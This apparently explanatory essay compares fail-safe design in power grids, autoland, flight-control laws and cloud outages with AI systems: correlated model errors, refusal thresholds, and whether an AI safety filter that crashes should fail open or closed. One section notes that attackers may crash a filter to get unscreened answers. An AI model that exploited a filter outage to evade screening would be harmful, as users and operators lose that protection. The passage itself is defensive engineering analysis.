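Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on large public test collections, one covering 349 models and another 71, and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97 percent of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, which were about 22 percent of all questions. Choosing different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee independence. More accurate models also agreed more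 in their errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

Majority voting did worse than the best single model when *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best model on 90.5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weaker models had an equal vote and an operator may not know in advance which model is best. Still, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If 15 models were independent and each right 80 percent of the time, their majority would be right on 99.6 percent of questions.

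On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a rule that refuses whenever any model disagrees could catch most of the errors. This one-out-of-fifteen design would also refuse every question that a single weak model got wrong.

A confidence threshold may not catch the shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 science questions, and all four missed six. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it across samples, so it would have received a high confidence score. The sample is very small, and one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. Flawed questions could also explain some of the agreement.

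These rates of shared error come from exam questions and will differ for other tasks, such as deciding whether to stop a machine. A fixed speed limit or a separate sensor might be a better second channel, because neither depends on the same kind of learning. Similarly, plants often trip on either pressure or temperature, so that a fault in one type of instrument leaves the other working.

Operators of AI systems can measure shared failures sooner than plant engineers, who may wait decades for enough failures to estimate a beta factor. A hospital can run two models on 10,000 scans with known diagnoses and count how many both get wrong. If each model errs on 10 percent and the errors are independent, the count should be about 100. If the count were 600, the second model would add little. The hospital would need to repeat the test with blurred scans, new scanners and sicker patients, because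 the conditions that make refusals cluster can also make models fail together.

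## How power grids, aircraft and cloud services keep a reduced service running

A chemical plant that shuts down by mistake loses some production, but its customers can usually wait. A power grid, an airliner or the network behind millions of websites can't pause so easily, because people depend on it every second. Engineers in these fields try to decide in advance which faults the service must survive and how much of it must keep running.

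### Equipment that protects itself at the grid's expense

Generation and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. When generators drop out, the grid's frequency falls below its normal value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe), and when customers drop out, it rises. Large deviations in frequency or voltage can damage equipment, so power plants and large customers have protection systems that disconnect them from the grid. This response is fail-safe for the owner's equipment, but each disconnection further disturbs a grid that is already in trouble.

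On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California reached a group of high-voltage lines. At 11:45 a.m. it caused a short circuit between two wires of one line, which protective equipment correctly cleared in about 0.04 seconds. Solar plants then stopped supplying 1,178 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The short circuit had not cut any of these plants off from the grid, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid.

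The grid lost about 700 MW of solar power because inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, miscalculated its frequency. They were set to trip within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 hertz. One full wave takes 16.7 milliseconds at 60 hertz, so the inverters had to respond to less than one wave of data. The grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, but the short circuit had distorted the voltage wave from which the inverters calculated it. Once tripped, they stayed off for about five minutes or longer.

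The grid lost roughly another 450 MW to "momentary cessation", in which an inverter stays connected but supplies no current while the voltage is more than 10 percent above or below normal. The voltage recovered almost at once, but these inverters took about two minutes to return to full output.

The false trips came partly from a misreading of NERC's standard, which set the range of frequencies within which a generator must stay connected. Outside that range a generator may trip if it needs to protect itself, but many manufacturers believed that it must. NERC recommended a short delay before frequency trips, so that inverters could stay connected through a distorted wave, and a return to full output within five seconds after momentary cessation. The grid operators found eleven such losses of solar output between the fire and May 2017. In October 2017 another Californian fire led to a loss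 of about 900 MW. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers that event.

### Data centres that leave together

Customers can also disrupt a grid by suddenly cutting their demand. On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in the Virginia utility Dominion's area. Many short circuits clear by themselves, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it, three times from each end. This fault was permanent, and the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* puts the longest dip at 66 milliseconds. Demand fell by about 1,500 MW, all of it at data centres.

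Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over during a dip, and those with batteries usually return to the grid moments later. But at some sites, if three dips occur within a minute, the controls switch to backup power and stay there until staff reconnect the site by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The repeated attempts to reconnect the line and the data centres' counting of dips were each sensible precautions, but together they caused most of the loss.

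The data centres' protection switched the sites to backup power, as the owners intended. This left surplus power on the grid, which raised frequency and voltage, though not dangerously, and operators switched off equipment that was supporting the voltage.

Two years later the loss was much larger. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two figures add up to more than Dominion's total of about 3,800 MW, but the findings are preliminary. Operators restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes, and NERC's standard allows 30. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, says the loss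 probably occurred because the data centres could not stay connected through the voltage disturbance.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a cascade of disconnections blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, sets out the sequence in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation. The trade publication Digital Substation gives the time of the full blackout.

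| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

The first three losses totaled 2,010 MW, about 6 percent of the 31,538 MW of demand that Spain and Portugal lost. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

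The cascade worked through reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between a grid and its equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it that day. When high voltage made them disconnect, they stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Each lost generator also reduced the power carried by some lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

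Whether such a cascade dies out depends on how much further loss each wave triggers. If every megawatt lost causes the loss of another *g* megawatts, an initial loss *L* grows to *L*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …), which equals *L*/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left to disconnect. In Virginia in 2026, the second wave was 37 percent of the first and was the last. In Spain, the second loss was twice the first, and the third was 1.3 times the second. These ratios are crude because each wave also had other causes, but they show why a modest first loss could end in a blackout.

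A narrow gap between normal voltage and the trip settings makes *g* larger, because a small rise then reaches the limits of many units at once. Portugal allowed up to 420 kV on its 400 kV network, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, which Digital Substation says left almost no margin before protection acted. Modern Power Systems reports that the first trip, in Granada, came from overvoltage protection when the 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV, below Spain's limit. At least ten of the trips broke the applicable rules, and some plants measured the voltage at the wrong place and disconnected without delay. Household-size solar units also shut down, and local network operators could not see it happening.

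Spain also had too little equipment working to hold the voltage down. Renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between their useful and reactive power, regardless of the voltage. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for years required many of these plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators switched the main voltage-lowering devices by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of that capacity was connected. The steps grid operators took earlier in the day to calm power swings between Spain and its neighbours had also raised the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK research centre UKERC, adds that the Spanish operator had already identified the gap in voltage control and was waiting for regulators to approve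 new rules.

The final safeguard was an automatic system that disconnects customers when the frequency falls. It activated in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines and can raise the voltage even further, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, and both run generators whose operation was under scrutiny. But its conclusion here matches ENTSO-E's finding that the defence plans could not handle an overvoltage.

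### A band for staying connected

Ride-through rules are the grid's answer to these cascades. They define a band of voltages and frequencies, with a time limit for each level, within which a unit must stay connected. Outside the band it may trip. The US engineering association IEEE published such a standard, IEEE 2800, in 2022 for large solar, wind and battery plants. Its main voltage requirements for solar and battery plants are:

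| Voltage, as a share of normal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | May trip |
| 110–120% | Stay connected for at least 1 second |
| 105–110% | Stay connected for at least 30 minutes |
| 90–105% | Run continuously |
| 70–90% | Stay connected for at least 6 seconds |
| 50–70% | Stay connected for at least 3 seconds |
| 25–50% | Stay connected for at least 1.2 seconds |

The plant must also keep supplying current through nearly all of this range, so momentary cessation like that during the Blue Cut fire would break the rule. IEEE standards are not binding until a regulator or grid operator adopts them. In July 2025, US federal regulators approved PRC-029-1, a NERC standard with similar limits. It is enforceable, though it exempts some older plants whose hardware cannot comply.

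Both standards also let a plant disconnect after repeated voltage disturbances, but only if there are more than four in ten seconds or more than six in two minutes. The 2024 Virginia event had six dips in 82 seconds. The voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, and each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second. A new solar plant would have had to stay connected throughout, but many data centres disconnected at the third dip.

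These rules cover generators, but data centres have no binding equivalent yet. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads. PJM says the first phase is due by 31 December 2026 but will not include ride-through, which NERC expects to cover in 2027.

Requiring equipment to stay connected across a wider band of conditions protects the grid but puts more stress on the equipment, so the limits have to stop short of what would destroy it. The equipment's owner bears the risk of damage, while everyone connected to the grid benefits. A data-centre company with good backup power gains little by staying connected, so it has little reason to follow a voluntary rule.

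### Landing after a fault

An airliner landing in thick fog can't stop, and its pilots may not see the runway in time to take over. Some aircraft therefore have fail-operational automatic landing systems, which can complete the landing after a fault. Cheaper, fail-passive systems disconnect after a fault without upsetting the aircraft's path, and the pilots must then land by hand or climb away.

Fail-operational landing systems use an alert height, often 100 or 200 feet above the runway. If part of the redundant equipment fails above that height, the crew normally abandon the approach and climb away, after which they can try again or go to another airport. If it fails below that height, the landing continues on the remaining equipment, because it is harder to start a climb safely so close to the ground and the landing will be over in seconds.

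An aircraft on a normal approach descends about 12 feet a second, so it takes roughly eight seconds to cover the last 100 feet. Suppose the system has two channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that a particular channel fails in the last ten seconds of the landing is about one in 3.6 million. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both do is about one in 13 trillion. But if 5 percent of failures affect both channels, as in the plant examples, the chance rises to about one in 72 million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so a third identical channel would do little to reduce it.

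The alert height also ensures that the last seconds begin with full redundancy. An aircraft that loses a channel above that height either turns back or continues under the stricter visibility limits for a fail-passive landing.

To provide this safety, the aircraft needs at least two autopilots, with duplicate sensors and separate power supplies. The airport's radio guidance needs a backup transmitter that takes over almost immediately. Controllers space aircraft farther apart in fog to keep them from disturbing the radio signal, so fewer can land each hour. Crews have to practise handling failures in a simulator, and an aircraft with one faulty component may have to divert when others can land.

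Testing also accounts for a large part of the cost. Engineers can't prove a failure rate below one in a billion hours with test flights alone, because that would take about 340,000 years of continuous flight without a failure. Instead, they analyse how each part can fail, simulate many landings with different winds and weights, inject faults, and check the simulator against real test landings. This works because they have good models of how an aircraft moves and how its parts break.

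### Flight controls that shed protections in steps

Many airliners have several degraded modes for failures in flight. On Airbus's A320 family, computers turn the pilots' side-stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, using sets of rules called control laws. As faults accumulate, the aircraft falls back from one law to the next.

| Control law | What the computers do | What the crew must manage |
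|---|---|---|
| Normal | Follow the pilots' commands within limits on pitch, bank, speed, load and the angle of the wings to the airflow | Flying within the protected range |
| Alternate | Follow the commands with fewer limits | Avoiding a stall or too steep a bank |
| Direct | Move the control surfaces in proportion to the stick | All the limits, with warnings to help |
| Mechanical backup | Nothing | Keeping the aircraft level with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while restoring the computers |

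At each step the aircraft drops the functions that need the most information. Stall protection requires reliable airflow measurements. Direct law needs little more than the stick position, so it still works when many sensors fail. The A320 also has seven flight control computers of three types. The two main types use different processors and software, so a single design error is less likely to disable both.

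Each added level of degradation gives pilots more behaviour to learn. The same stick movement has different effects under different control laws, and crews may experience the degraded ones only in a simulator. A degraded mode can also remove a protection when the crew most needs it, as on Air France 447.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

When a cloud service stops, its customers' payments, hospitals and websites may stop too. Before Google Cloud answers a request from a customer's software, its Service Control component checks that the customer has permission and has not used up its quota. On 12 June 2025, Service Control failed around the world, causing requests to fail. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by the ticketing company Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report, which describes how this happened.

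Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control, one region at a time. The gradual release did not expose the fault because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. That change came at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June. It contained blank fields and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

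Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Software can avoid such a rush by waiting a random and increasing time before each new attempt, but Service Control did not. As with the Virginia power line, attempts to restore the service added to the disturbance.

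Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests still go through if one check breaks. This is sensible for quota checks, since at worst some customers would briefly use more than their share. But if a permissions check fails open, it could expose one customer's data to another. Google's report doesn't list which checks would fail open, so the promise is hard to evaluate. Google also said it would roll out policy data gradually, which would limit the damage from a failure in either kind of check.

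### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that tells the model which traits of a request to look at. The file broke a limit of 200 traits, which had seemed generous when the model used about 60. Cloudflare (2025) reported that different parts of the network reacted in quite different ways:

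| Part of the service | What it did |
|---|---|
| New traffic-handling software | Returned error pages for traffic that depended on the bot filter |
| Old traffic-handling software | Gave every request a score of zero, so customers' rules against bots blocked many real visitors |
| Login checks for customers' private applications | Refused most new logins, but left existing sessions alone |
| Email filtering | Kept working, with less accurate spam detection |

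The first reaction is a plain fail-closed response. The old software kept handling requests but gave them a default score of zero, which meant "bot" under the customers' rules. The default was therefore closed for websites that used the score and open for those that did not, and Cloudflare could not have known which applied without looking at each customer's rules. Refusal was the right choice for the login checks, because letting unidentified people into private applications would have been worse than keeping employees out. The email filter lost one of its sources and continued without it, as a degraded mode should.

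The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first some files were good and some bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This made engineers suspect an attack. They replaced the file with an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began.

The second outage, on 5 December, affected 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves and lasted 25 minutes. The company was gradually rolling out protection against a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. During the rollout, engineers disabled an internal testing tool with an emergency switch built to stop faulty rules quickly. Nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so caused the outage by triggering a bug that had been in the code for years, according to Cloudflare (2025).

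After the December outage, Cloudflare said that a corrupt file should no longer stop traffic. The system would log the error, then either use a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it. Some services would "likely" let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Two weeks later, in a plan called *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare admitted that its own security checks had kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs.

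By May 2026 Cloudflare had adopted an order of preference for handling failures, which its *Code Orange* (2026) calls "fail stale". A component first falls back on its last good configuration. If it can't, it fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages with automatic checks, and more than 200 staff practised the emergency procedures in an April drill. The post doesn't describe a way for customers to choose between failing open and failing closed, so Cloudflare may not yet have kept its promise to offer one.

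An old configuration is usually a safer default than no filter or no service, but it loses value over time. An old bot model may miss a new kind of attack, and an old list of permissions may still admit an employee who left yesterday. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) observes that such decisions trade one risk for another. For example, rolling out the React update slowly would have limited the outage but left some websites exposed for longer to a flaw that attackers already knew about.

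### When an AI safety filter is unavailable

Many AI services have a similar component, a separate filter that screens requests or answers for dangerous content. If the filter crashes, the main model can still produce answers, and the operator must decide whether to release them.

The case for blocking requests when a safety filter fails is strongest when a single bad answer could do grave and permanent harm, such as by giving practical help with a biological weapon, because a blocked user can try again later but nobody can take back the answer. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to crash the filter. The case for continuing is that nearly all requests are harmless, the main model usually has some training to refuse dangerous ones itself, and blocking may cut off every user at once. It would disrupt a hospital that relies on the model to summarise records overnight, where dangerous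 requests are rare.

By Chow's rule, blocking is better when *q*, the share of requests that would lead to harm without the filter, is greater than *S*/*E*, the harm from a refusal divided by the harm from a harmful answer. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, blocking is better only if a harmful answer is more than 10,000 times as bad as a refusal. But attackers may discover during an outage that the filter is down and raise *q* to one in 100. Blocking is then better if a harmful answer is more than 100 times as bad as a refusal. Refusals also do more harm as the outage goes on, so *S*/*E* can rise along with *q*.

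The operator should also check whether the filter failed on one message or on all of them. If it crashes on one message while handling thousands of others normally, something in that message may have caused the crash, perhaps on purpose, and blocking it does little harm. If the filter fails on everything, as Google's policy check did, the operator can't infer anything about a particular request from the failure.

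The operator can often avoid both extremes by returning to the filter's previous version or switching to a simpler filter kept on separate equipment. The service could also answer questions on ordinary subjects and refuse those on a short list of dangerous ones. An AI agent could keep reading and drafting but lose the ability to send messages or spend money until the filter is working again. Each of these degraded modes needs testing before an outage. A backup filter that has never handled the full traffic may fail when all of it arrives, much like Google's overloaded database.

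### From a voltage band to an AI system

Engineers use much the same method for power grids, aircraft and cloud services. They define in advance the disturbances a system must withstand, require it to keep providing service within those limits, allow it to stop beyond them, and test both cases.

| System | Disturbance to survive | Service to keep | When it may stop | How engineers test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
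| Solar plant | Voltage and frequency errors of a set size and duration | Current to the grid | Outside the band, to protect its equipment | Artificial voltage dips, simulations and records from real faults |
| Automatic landing | A single fault below the alert height | The rest of the landing | After a fault higher up, by climbing away | Simulated landings with injected faults, and test flights |
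| Bot filter | A file it can't read | Traffic, using the last good file or no score | Where passing traffic would be worse than blocking it | Staged releases and drills |

Permission to stop is as important as the duty to continue, because a solar plant that stayed connected at any voltage would eventually burn out and could no longer help the grid. But the Blue Cut inverters show that rule writers must state clearly that stopping outside the band is optional.

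A robotaxi operator could write a similar requirement. For example, if traffic lights go dark in a third of the city for eight hours, no more than 1 percent of the fleet may block a lane at any time, and no car may block one for longer than two minutes. If mobile networks fail as well, cars may end their trips, but only after leaving the traffic lane. A regulator could check the traffic-light rule in a simulation and in a small closed area with the signals off. It could check the network rule by cutting the remote link to a few cars with no advance signal to their software.

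This requirement refers to traffic lights and mobile networks rather than the model's confidence, because confidence makes a poor boundary. Voltage has a unit, and an engineer can check an inverter's reading with a separate meter, but no meter exists for how unfamiliar a street scene is. The usual substitute is the model's confidence score, but the same conditions can make both the model's answers and its score unreliable, much as the short circuit distorted the inverters' frequency readings. Engineers fixed those readings by measuring for longer, but looking at a snow-covered sign for another second may not help a model that has never seen one.

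The end of the band is also hard to find. In the power plant test by Lawal and colleagues, the system refused nothing under mild shift and nearly everything under severe shift, and an operator with only those two tests could not have located the safe limit. A grid engineer has two main quantities to vary, voltage and frequency, whereas a driving scene varies in weather, light, road layout and the behaviour of everyone present, and the dangerous combination may be one that nobody thought to test.

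AI models also change often. A solar inverter that passed its tests keeps roughly the same limits for years, but a software update can change an AI model's limits overnight and make the old tests misleading. Operators can repeat a fixed set of tests after each update, but passing them is little evidence of how the model will behave in other conditions. Stopping outside the band is especially important for AI because the system will sometimes leave the band without detecting it. A speed limit in heavy rain or an agent's spending cap applies even if the model doesn't detect a problem.

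## Who should decide when a system stops

The developer can fix the speed limit, the spending cap and the confidence threshold for every customer, leave them to each operator, or set a range within which the operator chooses. After its outages, for example, Cloudflare said it might let customers decide whether some services fail open or closed.

The argument for letting operators choose has four premises:

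1. The right threshold depends on how much harm a refusal does.
2. That harm differs from site to site and from hour to hour.
3. The operator knows it better than the developer.
4. The operator answers for the result.

If all four premises are true, a developer that ships one fixed default is guessing a figure the operator could measure. The developer should instead offer a range of settings and explain what each one does. The width of the range should depend on how far each premise holds in practice.

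### What a choice is worth

Chow's rule makes the threshold depend on the harm from refusals, but some methods for deciding how much to automate leave this harm out. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) estimate risk by multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. More automation makes a failure more likely to lead to harm because people have fewer chances to catch the mistake. After adding the costs of automation and oversight, they find that the best level of automation is lower where failures are more severe, which supports different settings for different sites. But they assume that harm occurs only when the system fails and acts on the failure. Their model therefore counts no harm when a system stops and leaves a patient waiting, so an operator who relied on it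 would underestimate the danger of stopping.

The invented hospital example gives a rough estimate of how much local knowledge can help. The hospital's best threshold was 0.95 on a quiet day and 0.60 in the epidemic. If one day in ten is an epidemic day and the developer has to fix one threshold for every day, the best is 0.95, with an average cost of 5,500 per 1,000 scans. If the hospital could switch to 0.60 on epidemic days, the average cost would be 4,200, or 24 percent less.

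The saving shrinks if staff also loosen the threshold on quiet days, perhaps because a manager wants results sooner.

| Threshold | Loosened only in epidemics | Also on half of quiet days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 0.95, adjustable down to 0.60 | 4,200 | 6,225 | 8,250 |
| 0.95, adjustable down to 0.85 | 4,600 | 5,275 | 5,950 |

The wide range is better than the fixed threshold only if staff misuse it, by loosening the threshold, on fewer than about 32 percent of quiet days. The narrow range reduces the number saved from 1,300 to 900, but it stays better than the fixed threshold until misuse reaches about 67 percent of quiet days. A developer can learn how wide a range each customer can handle by logging when customers change the setting and under what conditions.

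### Pressure to keep running

Operators gain from keeping a system running, so they have a motive to disable its protection. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was weeks behind schedule when gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on board on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, later told federal investigators that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". Fire and gas detected by the sensors still showed up on a panel, but the alarm no longer sounded across the rig automatically. People on the bridge had to decide whether to sound it while many gas alarms were going off at once. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice.

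The case is weaker evidence about production pressure than it first appears. Williams testified that the rig's leaders did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., which is a complaint about the alarm's reliability. Most of the workers who died were close to the source of the gas, so an earlier alarm might not have saved them.

False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones when emergencies are rare. If gas leaks in one hour out of 10,000 and the alarm sounds falsely in one hour out of 200, the crew will hear about 50 false alarms for each real one, even if the alarm catches every leak. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with two other US agencies and six from abroad, advises operators of AI systems to compare false positives with real events in this way.

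Operators who lose control of the setting still have a motive to disable the stops. A crew that has no official way to silence an alarm can disconnect a wire, and nobody will log that. An official override with a time limit at least leaves a record, and the developer can see from a rising number of overrides that the system stops too often.

### When other people bear the harm

An operator that counts only its own losses will choose the wrong confidence threshold even if it measures them perfectly. Suppose a robotaxi stuck at a junction loses its company 1 in fares and causes delays worth 9 to everyone else, while a crash loses the company 100. The company's own figures imply a threshold of 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. Counting everyone's delay gives 1 − 10/100, or 0.90, so the company's cars stop far too readily. The data centres in Virginia had a similar incentive to leave the grid early. A drilling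 company has the opposite incentive, because it loses money for every hour its rig stops, while the crew and the coast bear much of the harm if the rig carries on.

Regulators can correct this by charging the operator for harm to others or by letting outsiders set some of the limits. California's vehicle rules give outsiders a little of this control by allowing local officials to order robotaxis out of an area.

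It is also often unclear who is responsible for the result. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that handing operational decisions to AI blurs responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. If a hospital lowers a threshold within the developer's approved range and a patient dies, the hospital and the developer can blame each other. Putting the range in writing and naming the person responsible for each change makes that dispute easier to settle, but it can also help a developer shift blame to a customer who had little idea what the setting did.

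### What the operator knows

Choosing the right threshold requires both the operator's knowledge of local conditions, such as how many radiologists are on duty tonight and which ward has lost power, and the developer's knowledge of how the score behaved at dozens of other sites. An operator given only a number such as 0.85 lacks the developer's knowledge and may assume the number means that 85 percent of answers will be right. And if a model's scores cluster at two extremes, as one model's did in tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, a large change in the threshold may have almost no effect.

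A better control would show the consequences of each setting. At 0.85, the hospital's screen could show that out of 1,000 scans, the system will label 700, get 34 of those wrong, and send 300 to a radiologist. Staff could then judge whether they have time to read 300 scans. But those figures come from past cases. In an epidemic the number of errors may be much higher, and neither the hospital nor the developer will know by how much until somebody checks recent answers against diagnoses. The screen should give the date and source of its figures and warn staff when current cases look different from past ones.

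### Decisions too fast for a person

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed software that reactivated old, unused code. The firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff halted it. Srivastava and Sah calculate that a halt within five minutes, together with human approval for unusual orders, would have cut the loss by 83 percent. That figure is only illustrative because it rests on a probability they assumed, but faster stopping would clearly have helped. Protective equipment on a power line can stop a short circuit before a person could notice it. At the Blue Cut fire, it did so in about 0.04 seconds.

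This objection applies to the person at the controls but not to the organisation that employs them, which can decide months in advance what its equipment will do within a tenth of a second. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four ways to divide the work between people and AI. The AI may act alone within fixed constraints, act while a person watches and can interrupt, wait for a person's approval, or work within goals and limits that people have set in advance. They recommend using several of these in one system. For example, balancing a grid within milliseconds would be fully automatic, while each step in restoring power after a blackout would need approval.

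### Stops that nobody may adjust

The rival view is that some stops should be the same everywhere, and that no operator should be able to change them. This view has a good mathematical reason behind it when an error is vastly worse than a refusal. If the loss from an error in the hospital were 100,000 instead of 100, the epidemic would lower the threshold only from 0.99995 to 0.9996. Local knowledge would then make little difference to the threshold, while misuse of the power to change it could be disastrous.

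A fixed stop also protects workers from their managers. A supervisor who wants more output can tell a press worker to switch off an adjustable guard, but not one that has no switch. Developers could apply the same reasoning to an AI system's refusal to help with a biological weapon, because no hospital or factory has a legitimate reason to set a lower standard.

Whoever writes a stopping rule may be wrong about whether stopping is safe. Japanese National Railways once required crews to stop a burning train immediately. In 1969 a sleeper train caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. The crew broke the rule, drove out of the tunnel and put out the fire without any deaths, but the railway punished them. When another train caught fire in the same tunnel in 1972, its crew obeyed the rule and thirty people died. The railway then changed its instructions so that a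 burning train would leave a tunnel before stopping.

A fixed stop makes sense when the device can halt safely everywhere it will operate and nobody depends on it to keep running, as with an industrial press but not a train.

### Four kinds of override

Some industries let people set aside an automatic stop under strict conditions.

Process plants bypass protective equipment to test or repair it without shutting down. A bypass makes the logic unit ignore a sensor or prevents a valve from closing. Under IEC 61511, staff may run the process with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough, such as an extra worker who watches a gauge and can close a valve by hand. With two-out-of-three voting, a bypassed sensor can count as a vote against tripping, which leaves a two-out-of-two system, or as a vote in favour, which leaves a one-out-of-two system.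 In the plant example with shared failures, the two-out-of-two system misses about 30 times as many demands as the one-out-of-two system, but the one-out-of-two system trips falsely far more often.

Warships and other military equipment may have a "battle short" switch, named after the old practice of bridging fuses before a battle so that they could not blow. The switch bypasses protection that would otherwise shut down equipment such as an overheating radar. In peacetime the shutdown saves an expensive radar, but during an attack, keeping it running for another ten minutes may matter more to the ship than having it afterwards.

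On trains in Europe, the default response to a passenger alarm depends on where the train is. If a passenger pulls the alarm while the train is leaving a platform, the brakes apply at once, because help is close by. Elsewhere, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes automatically, so it still stops if the driver has collapsed. A driver in a tunnel or on a bridge can override the braking and continue to a safer place.

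Pilots have the widest authority. A US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating and flight rules without prior permission, as far as is needed to meet the emergency.

| Override | Who may act | For how long | What goes on record |
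|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass in a process plant | Staff authorised under the site's procedure | Up to a maximum fixed in advance | Every bypass, in a log |
| Battle short | Usually the commanding officer or a delegate | While the threat lasts | Usually an entry in the ship's log |
| Passenger alarm | The driver | Until the train reaches a suitable place to stop | Typically the alarm and braking, on the train's data recorder |
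| Emergency authority in flight | The pilot in command | As long as the emergency requires | A written report, if the regulator asks for one |

When people have less time to act, safeguards rely less on permission beforehand and more on review afterwards. Plant staff can wait an hour for a signature, but a pilot can't. Pilots, drivers and sailors also have a reason to decide carefully because they are on board and share the danger. Sharing the danger doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the Deepwater Horizon disaster showed. A remote agent who helps a robotaxi through a junction from another country has less at stake, which is a reason to give that agent narrower authority and keep a fuller record of their decisions.

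Time limits are easier to enforce on an AI system's override than on a plant bypass, which a worker may forget to remove. The software can end the override automatically when its time runs out and warn staff a few minutes before.

### Analysing a stop as a hazard

Before writing such rules, an operator needs to know how a stop can cause harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats a stop as an action that can be unsafe. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong situation, end it too soon, or continue it too long. They then look for what could cause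 each of these cases.

A hypothetical AI controller manages the voltage for a town with 40 substations. Every minute it adjusts transformers and batteries, anticipating changes in rooftop solar power. When it stops, the equipment stays at its last settings until a simple regulator at each substation takes over. The regulators keep the voltage safe but waste some solar power, and they can't prepare for a sudden change.

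| Problem with the stop | How it could happen | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
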